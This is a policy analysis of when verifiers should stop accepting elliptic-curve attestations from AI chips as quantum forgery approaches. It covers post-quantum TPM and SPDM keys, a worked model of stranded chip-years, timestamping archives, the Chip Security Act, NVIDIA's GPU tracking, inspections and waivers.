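| TPM 2.0, version 1.85 | March 2026 | ML-DSA attestation keys, ML-KEM endorsement keys | wolfSSL's firmware TPM |

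PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* describes SPDM 1.4 as the first version to support post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange. DMTF, the industry body that publishes SPDM, also aligned version 1.4 with CNSA 2.0, the list of algorithms that NSA's purchase rules enforce (DMTF, 2025).

A TPM's endorsement key identifies the TPM, typically by letting it answer a challenge that no other TPM could. A certificate service can then certify a separate attestation key, which signs statements about the machine. Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced post-quantum versions of both keys. Buyers should check for PTP 1.07 as well as the version number, because the group defines a post-quantum-ready PC TPM as one that implements that additional document (Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance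 sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness*). In June 2026 Savage noted that the reference code for the new TPM specification was still in progress and that manufacturing would follow. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a working firmware version, which shows that the specification is usable, but this firmware doesn't upgrade the separate TPM chips in existing servers.

Microchip's CEC1736 controller sits outside the GPU on some NVIDIA systems and checks the GPU's firmware before it starts. The newer TS1800 supports ML-DSA and attestation, and Microchip (2026) planned general availability for the summer of 2026. A server maker could use such a controller to give a board a post-quantum identity. That identity would not replace the GPU's own, because an owner with physical access might connect the controller to a different GPU.

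### Larger keys and signatures

An attestation carries several keys and signatures, so the extra size of post-quantum ones adds up. The last column of the table below gives the total size for a chain of five certificates plus the signature on the report.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Chain and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 1,056 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 40,722 bytes |
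| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures at the highest strength | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | 179,072 bytes |

The main link between a processor and a GPU could carry any of these in a fraction of a millisecond. Servers also manage components over I2C, a much slower connection that DMTF considers insufficient for post-quantum cryptography. At I2C's basic speed of 100,000 bits per second, the elliptic-curve data would take about a tenth of a second, the ML-DSA data almost four seconds and the SLH-DSA data 16 seconds. DMTF also advised hardware makers to plan for the space constraints and implement the algorithms in silicon, but the circuits in chips already sold can't be changed.

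Fuse space is less of a problem, because a chip can regenerate its ML-DSA key pair from a 32-byte seed, which is shorter than a 48-byte P-384 private key.

A maker could also use different signature schemes at different levels of the certificate chain. The H100 gets its upper certificates from the driver, so large signatures in those certificates would take no space on the chip. If the root used SLH-DSA and the chips used ML-DSA, someone who later broke ML-DSA could not forge the root's signatures. The maker could then use the same root to certify replacement keys for any chips whose firmware could still derive them.

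## What cut-off date would suit AI chips, and how much notice?

The best acceptance cut-off depends on how many chips with only elliptic-curve keys will still be working when someone can first forge their signatures. If makers had stopped selling such chips early enough, verifiers could wait until the last ones went out of use. It is probably too late for that, so any date is likely to exclude some working chips, leave verifiers open to forgery for a while, or both.

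### From Mosca's inequality to a fleet of chips

Mosca's inequality, X + Y > Z, holds when the time an organisation's data must stay secret (X) plus the time it needs to migrate (Y) exceeds the time until a capable quantum computer exists (Z). Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, noted that systems needing long-term confidentiality have to migrate even sooner than others, but X is close to zero for a live attestation.

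*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, also replaced the secrecy term with the delay before migration starts. In its model, a migration that began in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, years before even the optimistic date of 2035 for a quantum computer. Assets were at risk only if migration started as late as about 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early.

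That result is too optimistic for AI chips. The owner of a coin can move it to a new key with a software transaction, but the owner of a chip with a fused key may have to wait until the chip wears out. Also, by the spring of 2026, Google and Cloudflare were planning for 2029, six years before the study's early date.

For chips, three quantities replace X, Y and Z:

- S, the date when makers sell the last chip that has only an elliptic-curve key
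- L, the number of years a chip stays in service
- F, the earliest plausible date of forgery

The last old chips retire at S + L. If that comes before F, verifiers can set the acceptance cut-off, C, anywhere between the two dates at no cost. If it comes after F, there is a gap, and any cut-off inside the gap divides it in two:

(S + L − C) + (C − F) = S + L − F

The first bracket is the working life that the newest chips lose, and the second is how long verifiers accept forgeable signatures. Moving C only trades one for the other. To reduce the total, makers have to stop selling old chips sooner or give new keys to chips already in use.

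F is the hardest of these dates to estimate. Alam (2026), in *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN*, recommended using a range for every term in Mosca's inequality instead of relying on a single predicted date. The early end of the range matters most for a cut-off, because a forger who succeeds early may keep it secret.

### A worked example

Suppose makers sell 1 million chips with only elliptic-curve keys at the end of 2025, 2 million at the end of 2026 and 4 million at the end of 2027. All later chips have post-quantum keys. Each chip works for six years, and verifiers reject elliptic-curve attestations after 31 December 2031.

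The 2025 chips lose nothing because they retire on the cut-off date anyway. The 2026 chips lose one year each and the 2027 chips lose two, so the fleet loses 2 million + 8 million = 10 million chip-years, almost a quarter of its working life of 42 million chip-years.

If makers stop selling the old design after 2026, the cut-off strands only 2 million chip-years. The last year of sales matters so much because its chips are the most numerous and the furthest from retirement. If makers continued selling past 2027 and sold 8 million more old chips at the end of 2028, each would lose three years, and the total would rise from 10 million to 34 million.

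Suppose forgery becomes possible in mid-2030. Verifiers would continue to accept forgeable signatures for 18 months, until the end of 2031. Ending sales a year earlier wouldn't shorten that period by itself, but it would make an earlier cut-off more practical.

| Acceptance cut-off | Chip-years stranded, sales until 2027 | Chip-years stranded, sales until 2026 | Exposure to forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
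| End of 2029 | 24 million | 8 million | none |
| Mid-2030 | 20.5 million | 6.5 million | none |
| End of 2030 | 17 million | 5 million | 6 months |
| End of 2031 | 10 million | 2 million | 18 months |
| End of 2032 | 4 million | none | 30 months |
| End of 2033 | none | none | 42 months |

If sales of old chips ended in 2026, verifiers could eliminate the whole period of exposure and strand 6.5 million chip-years, fewer than the larger fleet would lose with a cut-off at the end of 2031. To avoid both exposure and stranded chip-years, makers would have had to sell the last old chip by mid-2024, before any of the sales in the example.

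The result depends on the assumption that chips last six years. A cut-off at the end of 2031 would strand no chips if they lasted four years, but 24 million chip-years if they lasted eight. A company's accounts may be a poor guide to service life, because a chip that one owner has written off can work for years in someone else's data centre. A regulator that wants to track exported chips has to count those years too.

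### Separate dates for issuance and acceptance

If a regulator set only an acceptance cut-off, makers could keep selling old chips until shortly before it. Certificate authorities did much the same with SHA-1, selling certificates that expired after the date when browsers planned to reject them. But with only an issuance cut-off, verifiers could go on accepting old signatures for as long as the last old chips ran.

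If the two dates are one service life apart, no chip loses any of its service life. Browsers could reject SHA-1 certificates about a year after authorities stopped issuing them because a website could replace its certificate. NSA's dates for new purchases and for mandatory use are five years apart, so a GPU with a six-year life bought on the last day of 2026 would lose one year of use, as in the second version of the example.

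The issuance rule should apply to the date the maker certifies a chip's key. A sale date is easier to dispute because distributors hold stock and owners resell chips. A dishonest maker could still backdate the certificate, as WoSign did, and so could a forger who had recovered the maker's signing key.

The maker can prevent this by closing its registry of old keys on the issuance cut-off date and publishing it under a post-quantum signature. Verifiers would then reject any old key that wasn't in the registry, including keys for chips that don't exist.

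An issuance cut-off at the end of 2026 is no longer practical, because no AI chip on sale is known to contain the post-quantum version of Caliptra and the rule might halt sales. A regulator could introduce the requirement in two steps. From the end of 2027, every new chip would need a lasting secret from which an update could derive an ML-DSA key. From a later date, new chips would have to leave the factory with a working post-quantum identity. NSA has similarly asked its vendors to make all new hardware at least upgradeable. Being upgradeable protects a chip's attestations only if its maker releases the update and the chip enrols its new key before forgery becomes possible.

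### Could other evidence support an old attestation?

A verifier could accept old attestations only alongside other evidence, as a middle option between full acceptance and rejection. This resembles NIST's "deprecated" status but requires more from the chip's owner.

The extra evidence is useful only if a quantum attacker cannot forge it as well. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) points out that Trusted Platform Modules establish trust through the same threatened kind of public-key signature. Most CPU attestations have this weakness too. Someone who can forge the GPU's report can probably forge these as well, so a verifier gains little by also asking for reports from the server's CPU and Trusted Platform Module.

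A maker that shares a secret with each chip could offer a better check, with no public key to attack. The verifier sends a nonce, the chip returns a hash of the nonce and the secret, and the maker computes the same hash to confirm it. AMD may hold suitable secrets, but NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the private device keys. Anyone who stole the maker's database could impersonate every chip in it. Vought told US agencies in a technical appendix to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, which could rule this method out for them.

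Physical inspection doesn't depend on cryptography, and a regulator would not have to visit every chip. Suppose 5% of the chips an owner reports don't exist. If an inspector asks to see 60 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the nonexistent ones is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 1% don't exist, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 for the same confidence. These sample sizes hold whether the owner reports ten thousand chips or a million. The inspector would have to examine the hardware as well as its signature, because a forger could load a recovered key into another device.

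Inspection can confirm that a chip exists and where it is, but it can't show which firmware the chip ran last month. It is also too slow for a cloud customer who has seconds to decide whether to send a decryption key. A middle stage between acceptance and rejection therefore suits a regulator that mainly wants to count chips, but confidential-computing services would do better to skip it.

The regulator would have to start asking for additional evidence before forgery became plausible. In the example, starting in January 2030 would cover all 18 months of exposure without stranding any more chips. The stage also needs a fixed end date, or owners will treat it as a permanent alternative to replacing their hardware.

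### The date of signing or the date of checking

For a live attestation, these dates are almost the same. The verifier should apply the acceptance cut-off by its own clock and ignore any date in the report or its certificates.

Archived reports are harder to judge. If a chip signed an honest report in 2028, the report is still true in 2032, so the date of signing is what ought to matter. But the signature can't establish that date once forgery is possible. A chip's owner could backdate a report in 2032 as follows:

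1. The owner takes the chip's public key from an old certificate and recovers the private key with a quantum computer.
2. The owner writes a report with firmware hashes that were current in 2028 and whatever settings the regulator required at the time.
3. The owner inserts a nonce that the regulator really sent to that chip in 2028.
4. The owner signs the report with the recovered key and presents it as the original.

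The forged report passes every cryptographic check. Adding a date wouldn't help, because the forger would write the date too. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), written for NIST, explains that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless there is separate reason to trust it.

A regulator that had kept the original could show that the two reports differ, but the owner could accuse the regulator of forging its copy. That would be a serious problem under a treaty between rival states. Both sides would benefit from proof of age that neither controls.

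### Preserving old records

A trusted timestamp can supply that proof. The regulator computes a hash of the report, including its signature, and sends it to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The IETF's Network Working Group says in its requirements for such authorities that a timestamp on a signature proves the signature existed before the stated date. The nonce sets the earliest possible signing time, if there is a reliable record of when the regulator issued it. Together, the timestamp and nonce might show that a chip signed between 10:00:00 and 10:00:05 on a certain day.

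The timestamp's own signature has to stay secure for as long as the evidence has to last. Barker required it to be at least as strong as the application needs, and an RSA timestamp would become forgeable at the same time as the report. According to the security company Encryption Consulting, most public timestamp authorities don't yet offer post-quantum signatures. NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing Barker's document because newer ANSI and ISO standards cover timestamps more fully, so a regulator designing an archive would start from those standards.

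The quantity of records is not a serious obstacle. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) calls the threat "harvest-now, forge-later" and compares three defences:

| Method | What the archive's operator does | Estimated work | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signatures | adds a post-quantum signature to each new record | one extra signature per record | the same system as before |
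| Re-signing | signs each old record again with a post-quantum key | about 34 minutes for 10 million records on one processor core | that the operator signed honestly and nobody had altered the records |
| Hash trees | groups old records into trees and signs only the top hashes | under 5 seconds of signing for 100 million records in groups of 4,096, plus the hashing | that the operator built the trees honestly |

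Hybrid signatures would need new keys in the chips, but the other two methods work on reports from old hardware. If all 7 million chips in the example attested once a day, a regulator could cover each day's reports with one hash tree and one signature. Proving that a report was in the tree would take 23 hashes, or 1,104 bytes with SHA-384. The regulator could also send each day's top hash to other governments and to newspapers. It could not change an old report without contradicting their copies, even if someone later broke the signature algorithm.

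Census Labs' *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* argues against re-signing because a new signature attests only to the moment of signing. The company recommends checking each old signature while its algorithm is still trustworthy, then protecting the record and the results of the check with renewable timestamps. For a chip, the record should include the certificate chain, the revocation responses and NVIDIA's reference values. Without these, a later auditor could confirm the attestation report's age but not whether it had been valid.

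This work must be finished by F, the date of the earliest plausible forgery, rather than by the acceptance cut-off. In the example, a timestamp from 2031 would show only that a report existed in 2031, when forgers had already been at work for months. A regulator that waited for the cut-off before protecting its archive might not be able to rely on any of the reports in it, so it should timestamp reports as they arrive.

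### The case for a late date

The main argument for waiting is that an earlier cut-off would strand more hardware. In the example, moving the cut-off from the end of 2031 to mid-2030 would strand another 10.5 million chip-years to guard against an attack that might not come as early as predicted. Owners who needed valid attestations would have to replace chips that otherwise worked well.

The replacements are also still changing. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists a May 2026 report on the competition for additional signature schemes, and an April 2026 draft of new versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages. The new SLH-DSA versions could suit a maker's root key, which signs very few certificates. A maker that committed its chips to a design in 2027 might miss better options. The attack on HAWK and the recent results on lattices also show that a new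 scheme can weaken quickly.

This second objection applies mostly to chips that rely on one new algorithm. Hybrid signatures and a hash-based root key would reduce that dependence. Waiting for a perfect algorithm would mean selling more chips whose only signature is known to fail against a quantum computer.

### The case for an early date

A forger with a key near the top of the certificate chain can imitate any number of chips, so the damage they can do doesn't shrink as old chips retire. A verifier that still accepts elliptic-curve signatures for the last thousand chips is as exposed as one that accepts them for millions, unless the maker has closed its registry.

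This suggests a rule for choosing the date. Let p be the probability that someone can already forge attestations, h the yearly harm if they can, n the number of old chips still in service, and v the yearly value of letting each one attest. Verifiers should stop accepting old signatures once p × h exceeds n × v.

Suppose, for illustration, that h is $10 billion and v is $500. With 7 million old chips, n × v is $3.5 billion, so verifiers should wait until the probability of forgery reaches 35%. If an earlier issuance cut-off left only 3 million old chips, the threshold would fall to 15%, so verifiers could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

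Rejecting old signatures too soon is also easier to notice and correct than rejecting them too late. Owners will complain at once, and the operator can switch acceptance back on, although some owners may already have scrapped their chips. If verifiers wait too long, they will not notice a careful forger.

Most official deadlines fall before the end of the example fleet's life. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that governments now set deadlines without tying them to any forecast of a quantum computer, and that under the EU's roadmap, high-risk uses should migrate by the end of 2030. Under the US executive order, agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures in their most important systems.

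A regulator counting chips like those in the example could defensibly set the cut-off at the end of 2031 if it closes the registry and asks for other evidence from 2030. A service that releases valuable secrets based on an attestation alone should stop doing so by the end of 2029, because it has no comparable second check. P-256 needs a much earlier date than both of these. If the suspected weakness in 256-bit curves is real, F could already have passed for some Intel processors.

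### How much notice to give

Owners can adapt to a cut-off date only if they know it before they buy. Suppose a regulator announced the 2031 cut-off in January 2027. Of the 10 million stranded chip-years, 2 million would belong to people who had bought without warning in 2026. The other 8 million would belong to people who bought at the end of 2027 knowing they would get four years of attestation from a six-year chip. These later buyers could demand a lower price or choose a chip with a post-quantum key. The announcement would put most of the loss on buyers who had accepted it, though it would not by itself reduce the total.

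Makers also need notice of the issuance cut-off, so that they have time to design chips that comply. If a new chip takes three years to design, a rule announced in January 2027 cannot change the design of chips that go on sale at the end of that year. It can only affect which existing designs makers sell and whether they release updates. The 102 days that Google gave websites to abandon P-256 would be far too short for chip makers.

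Buyers also need to be able to tell which chips the rule covers. Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026) gives the cybersecurity agency CISA until 19 March 2027 to publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that software can assess automatically. If makers had to supply such a list with every chip, a buyer could check whether the chip's identity key was post-quantum, or at least replaceable.

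Warnings should then become harder to ignore as the cut-off approaches. Chrome put the most pressure on websites whose certificates would outlast its deadline. For chips, that pressure belongs at the point of sale. A possible schedule for the example is:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The regulator announces both cut-offs and the grounds for bringing them forward. Sellers start stating the last day on which each chip's attestations will count. |
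| End of 2027 | Makers stop certifying chips that can't have a post-quantum key, and close the registry of old keys. |
| 2028 and 2029 | Verifiers accept old attestations but return a warning that includes the final date. Chips that can enrol new keys do so. |
| 2030 and 2031 | The regulator accepts old attestations only from chips in the registry whose owners allow inspections. |
| Mid-2031 | Verifiers reject old attestations for an hour on an announced day, and later for a whole day. |
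| 31 December 2031 | Verifiers accept old attestations for the last time. |

The trial rejections would reveal systems that nobody had remembered to update, like the security products that upset Mozilla's first SHA-1 ban.

In its first announcement, the regulator should reserve the right to move the acceptance cut-off earlier and list the grounds for doing so. It might give a year's notice if a new quantum computer or algorithm made forgery likely sooner than expected, 90 days if the best known attack on a curve fell below 2^112 steps, the lowest strength in NIST's table, and no notice if someone presented a forged attestation. OMB has kept the power to revise its guidance as risks and products change, but Vought did not list events that would trigger an earlier date. Owners can prepare better if they know the triggers, for instance by deciding which chips they would replace first.

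The regulator should not keep a similar right to postpone. In the example, a one-year extension would recover 6 million chip-years but lengthen the exposure to forgery from 18 months to 30. The prospect of an extension would also change what people buy beforehand. A buyer at the end of 2027 who believes the date will hold expects to lose two years of attestation. If the buyer sees an even chance of a two-year extension, the expected loss falls to one year, which weakens the reason to pay more for a post-quantum chip. More buyers would then choose old chips, and the owners of those chips would press for the extension.

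This happened in a milder form with SHA-1, when Microsoft's plan to review its dates gave certificate authorities, in Sleevi's view, a reason not to take the dates seriously. An extension also penalises the companies that paid to migrate on time, while their slower competitors save money. A regulator can give individual waivers to owners who have good reasons for missing the date and keep the deadline for everyone else.

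## Who could enforce the cut-off, and what happens to chips that miss it?

As of 5 December 2026, no law or export licence has been confirmed to rely on AI chip attestations, though licence conditions are often confidential, so one may exist out of public view. Today's verifiers are chip makers, cloud companies and their customers, who check attestations to protect data and software. A cut-off set by a regulator is therefore hypothetical, although a bill that could give attestations a legal role is close to passing in the US Congress.

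### Where US law stands

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department, which runs export controls on AI chips, to require protection against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (*Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). By July, sponsors expected to attach the bill and two related ones to the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

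On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. One of the related bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would increase the reward for smuggling them.

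The House committee's version gave Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms and that on-site audits alone would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, location pings and "company attestations". The last seems to mean statements by a company rather than signatures by a chip. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let US-headquartered companies certify that they kept continuous control of their chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without checking a chip's signature.

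Location pings would rely on the chip's signature. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from within about 100 kilometres of the server. The chip has to sign the reply, because otherwise any computer near the server could answer in its place. Someone who had recovered the chip's private key could leave a laptop with that key near the server and ship the chip abroad.

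CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says such checks would build on the remote attestation already in modern GPUs. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them.

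The committee's wording could make a later cut-off harder to impose. The committee asked for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law. A literal reading would tie the standard to what chips could do in December 2026, when no chip on sale was known to have a post-quantum identity. Commerce would need some other power to raise the standard later. The wording also seems to leave out chips already abroad until someone moves or resells them.

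CAIS Action Fund expects companies to run the checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. A verifier that NVIDIA ran for these checks would probably not be a federal system, so NIST's dates would bind it only if Commerce made them a condition.

### NVIDIA's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA also plans to apply the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. It is unclear whether those rules give any weight to chip attestations.

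Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that NVIDIA had given no start date for the requirement. It also cited an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. At that precision, a check could distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian city across the strait.

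*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will send inspectors to sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. NVIDIA could add a cut-off date for old signatures to these terms without any new law. It could also relax the terms if they started to reduce its sales.

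### Who could refuse an old attestation

NVIDIA has the most direct control over its chips' attestations. It could program its verification service to reject elliptic-curve reports starting on a chosen date. It can't edit the verifiers that customers run, but Gu and colleagues found that those verifiers rely on NVIDIA's revocation checks and reference values. According to Intel (2026), Intel's verification service needs the same information from NVIDIA even when it checks GPU reports with a local verifier.

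NVIDIA could also let certificates expire. Intel published sample results for two Blackwell GPUs whose certificate chains expire on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no set expiry. The certificates on the reference values expire much sooner, in October and December 2027. If NVIDIA stopped renewing the reference-value certificates for an old product, standard verifiers would no longer accept that product's reports. But one reference file serves every chip with the same firmware version, so this would also exclude any chips that had enrolled a post-quantum key.

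A customer could get around NVIDIA's refusal by storing old reference values and removing the expiry and revocation checks, but this would mainly put the customer's own data at risk. NVIDIA has less influence over owners who never attest, because a GPU can run with confidential computing switched off.

Other enforcers could refuse different things:

| Enforcer | What it can refuse | Whom it cannot reach |
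|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | verdicts, reference values, support and further sales | owners who never attest and buy second-hand |
| Cloud customer | its data and decryption keys | providers with plenty of other customers, and AI companies that own their chips |
| Public buyer | a contract to buy or rent chips | private fleets, including its own suppliers' other data centres |
| Export authority | licences for more chips or for resale | owners at home, and holders of smuggled chips |
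| Parties to an international agreement | credit for the chips that another party declares | non-members and hidden data centres |

Cloud customers can enforce the cut-off immediately, without anyone's permission, by changing their verifiers' settings. Export authorities can impose a much heavier loss, but only on companies that want something from them. The authorities also generally need the host government's consent to inspect a site abroad.

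NVIDIA and the Commerce Department together would enforce the cut-off better than any single enforcer. NVIDIA can run the check, but it has mixed motives for setting the date because an early cut-off would help it sell replacements and a late one would please the large customers who bought the old chips. Commerce can punish violations but does not run a verifier. It could set the cut-off itself, have NVIDIA's service apply it, and make each licence conditional on either an accepted attestation or an inspection.

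No international agreement that relies on chip attestations is in force, and such an agreement would need a different arrangement. A rival government would have good reason to distrust an American company's verification of attestations if that company held the root key and could certify chips that don't exist. The parties would probably want a jointly run verifier and a registry of chip keys that each had copied before the cut-off.

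### What an owner loses

When browsers reject a website's certificate, the site immediately loses visitors, so its operator has an urgent reason to fix the problem. By contrast, the owner of a chip whose attestation is rejected may lose nothing. How much the cut-off matters depends on who wanted the attestation.

Suppose a cloud provider earns $15,000 a year from an old GPU and could earn 10% more by renting it to confidential computing customers. If the GPU's attestations were rejected after the cut-off, the provider would lose that extra $1,500 a year, which would not justify buying a $30,000 replacement early. It would probably move those customers to its newer chips and rent the old ones to people who don't need attestation. This would be a good result, because the customers' data would be safe and the old hardware would still be useful. The regulator would not need to add a penalty.

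A company that holds chips under an export licence might behave differently. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and can make an extra $10 million by selling 500 of them to smugglers. If it must account for every chip, a random inspection of 60 has about a 95% chance of exposing the sale. If exposure would lose the company $100 million in future business, the expected loss from cheating is about $95 million, far more than the gain.

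If the regulator excuses chips from all checks once they miss the cut-off, a company can sell its oldest chips and keep them on its books with almost no expected loss. To close this loophole, the regulator has to make owners account for rejected chips in some other way. Owners should have to provide the evidence, rather than leaving the regulator to prove that a chip has gone.

The holder of smuggled chips never wanted a regulator to check them and would ignore the cut-off. But the licensed company that sold those chips still has to explain where they went. Forged attestations would be a convenient way to do that, and a cut-off stops the company from using them.

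Finding the smuggled chips requires methods that don't rely on a chip's signature, such as informants and customs searches. Faisal reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information about such violations. The Chip Security Act would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

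A cut-off could make smuggling cheaper. Old chips would lose value for buyers who need attestations but not for buyers who want to avoid them, so smugglers might be able to buy the chips at a discount. Controls on resale would therefore matter more just before and after the date. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would help because it covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

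### What could follow rejection

For most licensed owners, the natural next step is a physical inspection. If a visit cost $50,000, inspection would cost $5 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips, but $500 per chip at a site with 100. Inspection is therefore a sensible substitute for attestation at large data centres but an expensive one for small owners.

The visits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them by moving incriminating equipment. An owner with several sites could also move chips to whichever site was about to be inspected. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting the sites on the same day or by sealing the servers they had counted. To confirm that a server contains working GPUs, they could time it on a calculation too large for slower hardware to finish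 quickly enough. They would have to supply the calculation themselves and make sure that the server wasn't sending it to another machine.

Adding an external controller with a post-quantum key would be cheaper than replacing a GPU. The key would identify only the controller, so an inspector would have to check the GPU and then seal the two together. Later attestations would show that the controller was still responding, and a broken seal at the next visit would mean that someone might have moved the GPU. Inspectors would still have to visit, but less often.

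A regulator could also restrict what rejected chips may do. A ban on using them for confidential computing needs little enforcement, because careful customers will withhold their keys anyway. A ban on training large AI models would be much harder to enforce, because the regulator would need to know what the chips were running and could no longer trust the chips' own reports. A physical limit would be easier to check. Training a large model usually takes thousands of GPUs that exchange data over fast connections, so inspectors could confirm that the old machines lacked those connections.

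A trade-in scheme would give owners a discount on new chips in return for old ones. In the example of 7 million chips, 6 million would still have some working life left at the cut-off at the end of 2031. Subsidizing the replacement of all of these at $2,000 each would cost $12 billion, which is more than the loss the scheme is meant to offset. The 10 million chip-years of attestation lost to the cut-off are worth $5 billion, at $500 per chip-year.

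Trade-ins make more sense for chips under export licences, because nobody can smuggle a chip its owner has returned. The manufacturer would need to record each return and mark the chip's key as retired in its registry. The offer would also have to compete with smugglers' prices. If a smuggler would pay $15,000 for a chip and the manufacturer offered $10,000, the scheme would attract mostly owners who never intended to cheat.

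The harshest option is to order an owner to return or destroy its chips. This would be hard to justify when an honest owner's only problem is an old signature and inspectors can still visit. It is more reasonable when an owner refuses inspections or cannot explain missing hardware. Someone independent would have to witness the destruction, because an owner could otherwise sell the chips and report them as scrapped.

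### Waivers

Some owners will have good reasons to miss the deadline. Their replacements may arrive late, or a long scientific calculation may depend on a machine they can't easily change. The cloud customer or export authority that a forgery would harm should decide whether to grant a waiver. A manufacturer should not decide alone, because it would be tempted to favour its largest customers.

A waiver should let the owner keep using the chip without making verifiers accept its old signature, because even a good reason for delay does nothing to prevent forgery. During the waiver, a regulator could ignore the chip's attestations and require regular inspections instead. Mozilla did something similar in 2016, when it let payment terminals keep running on new SHA-1 certificates that Firefox would reject.

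A one-year waiver should be long enough for most owners to obtain replacements. The authority might allow one renewal if the supplier confirmed a delay in writing. Each waiver should list the chips it covers and the date the owner will replace them. Owners with waivers should pay for the extra inspections so that those who migrated on time don't bear the cost.

To keep waivers from becoming permanent, the authority could set a falling limit on their number before it receives any applications. In the example, it might allow waivers for 300,000 chips in 2032 (5% of the 6 million remaining), 120,000 in 2033 (2% of the same 6 million), and none after that. Each waiver should also end automatically unless an official renews it. NSA had to revoke eight years of waivers at once, which suggests how easily temporary exceptions can build up.

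Waivers should usually be public. If the authority published each holder's name, the number of chips, the reason and the end date, competitors could object to favouritism and outsiders could count the exceptions. It could omit the chips' exact locations to avoid helping thieves. For military or intelligence systems, it might publish only totals and give the details to an independent auditor.

### Is a forgeable attestation better than none?

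Most owners are honest, and their old chips will keep producing true reports after forgery becomes possible. Rejecting all these reports would discard easily collected evidence and subject many innocent owners to inspections.

The value of that evidence depends on how many cheaters can forge attestations. Suppose that 5% of owners cheat, that honest owners pass the check 99% of the time, that cheaters who cannot forge attestations pass 1% of the time, and that those who can always pass.

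| Share of cheaters who can forge | Chance that an owner who passes is a cheater |
|---|---|
| none | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 170 |
| 50% | about 1 in 38 |
| all | about 1 in 20 |

Without any check, the chance would be 1 in 20. So if only a tenth of cheaters can forge, the old attestation is still quite informative about a typical owner.

But the cheaters who can forge attestations are unlikely to be typical. The first will probably have a state's support and may also have the most chips to hide. Suppose that 50 small companies each hide 100 chips, while one state-backed company hides 100,000 and can forge attestations. Even if the check exposes all 50 small companies, it misses more than 95% of the hidden chips. The old signatures would therefore be least useful to a regulator worried about large secret data centres.

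Regulators and cloud companies could still collect old reports for maintenance after the cut-off. An honest owner might learn from a report that a chip was running firmware with a known vulnerability. A regulator could also treat a failed report as a reason for an extra inspection, but it should never cancel an inspection because a report passed, since a forger could then keep inspectors away by forging a pass. The regulator should choose some sites at random from all owners, including those whose chips have never failed a check.
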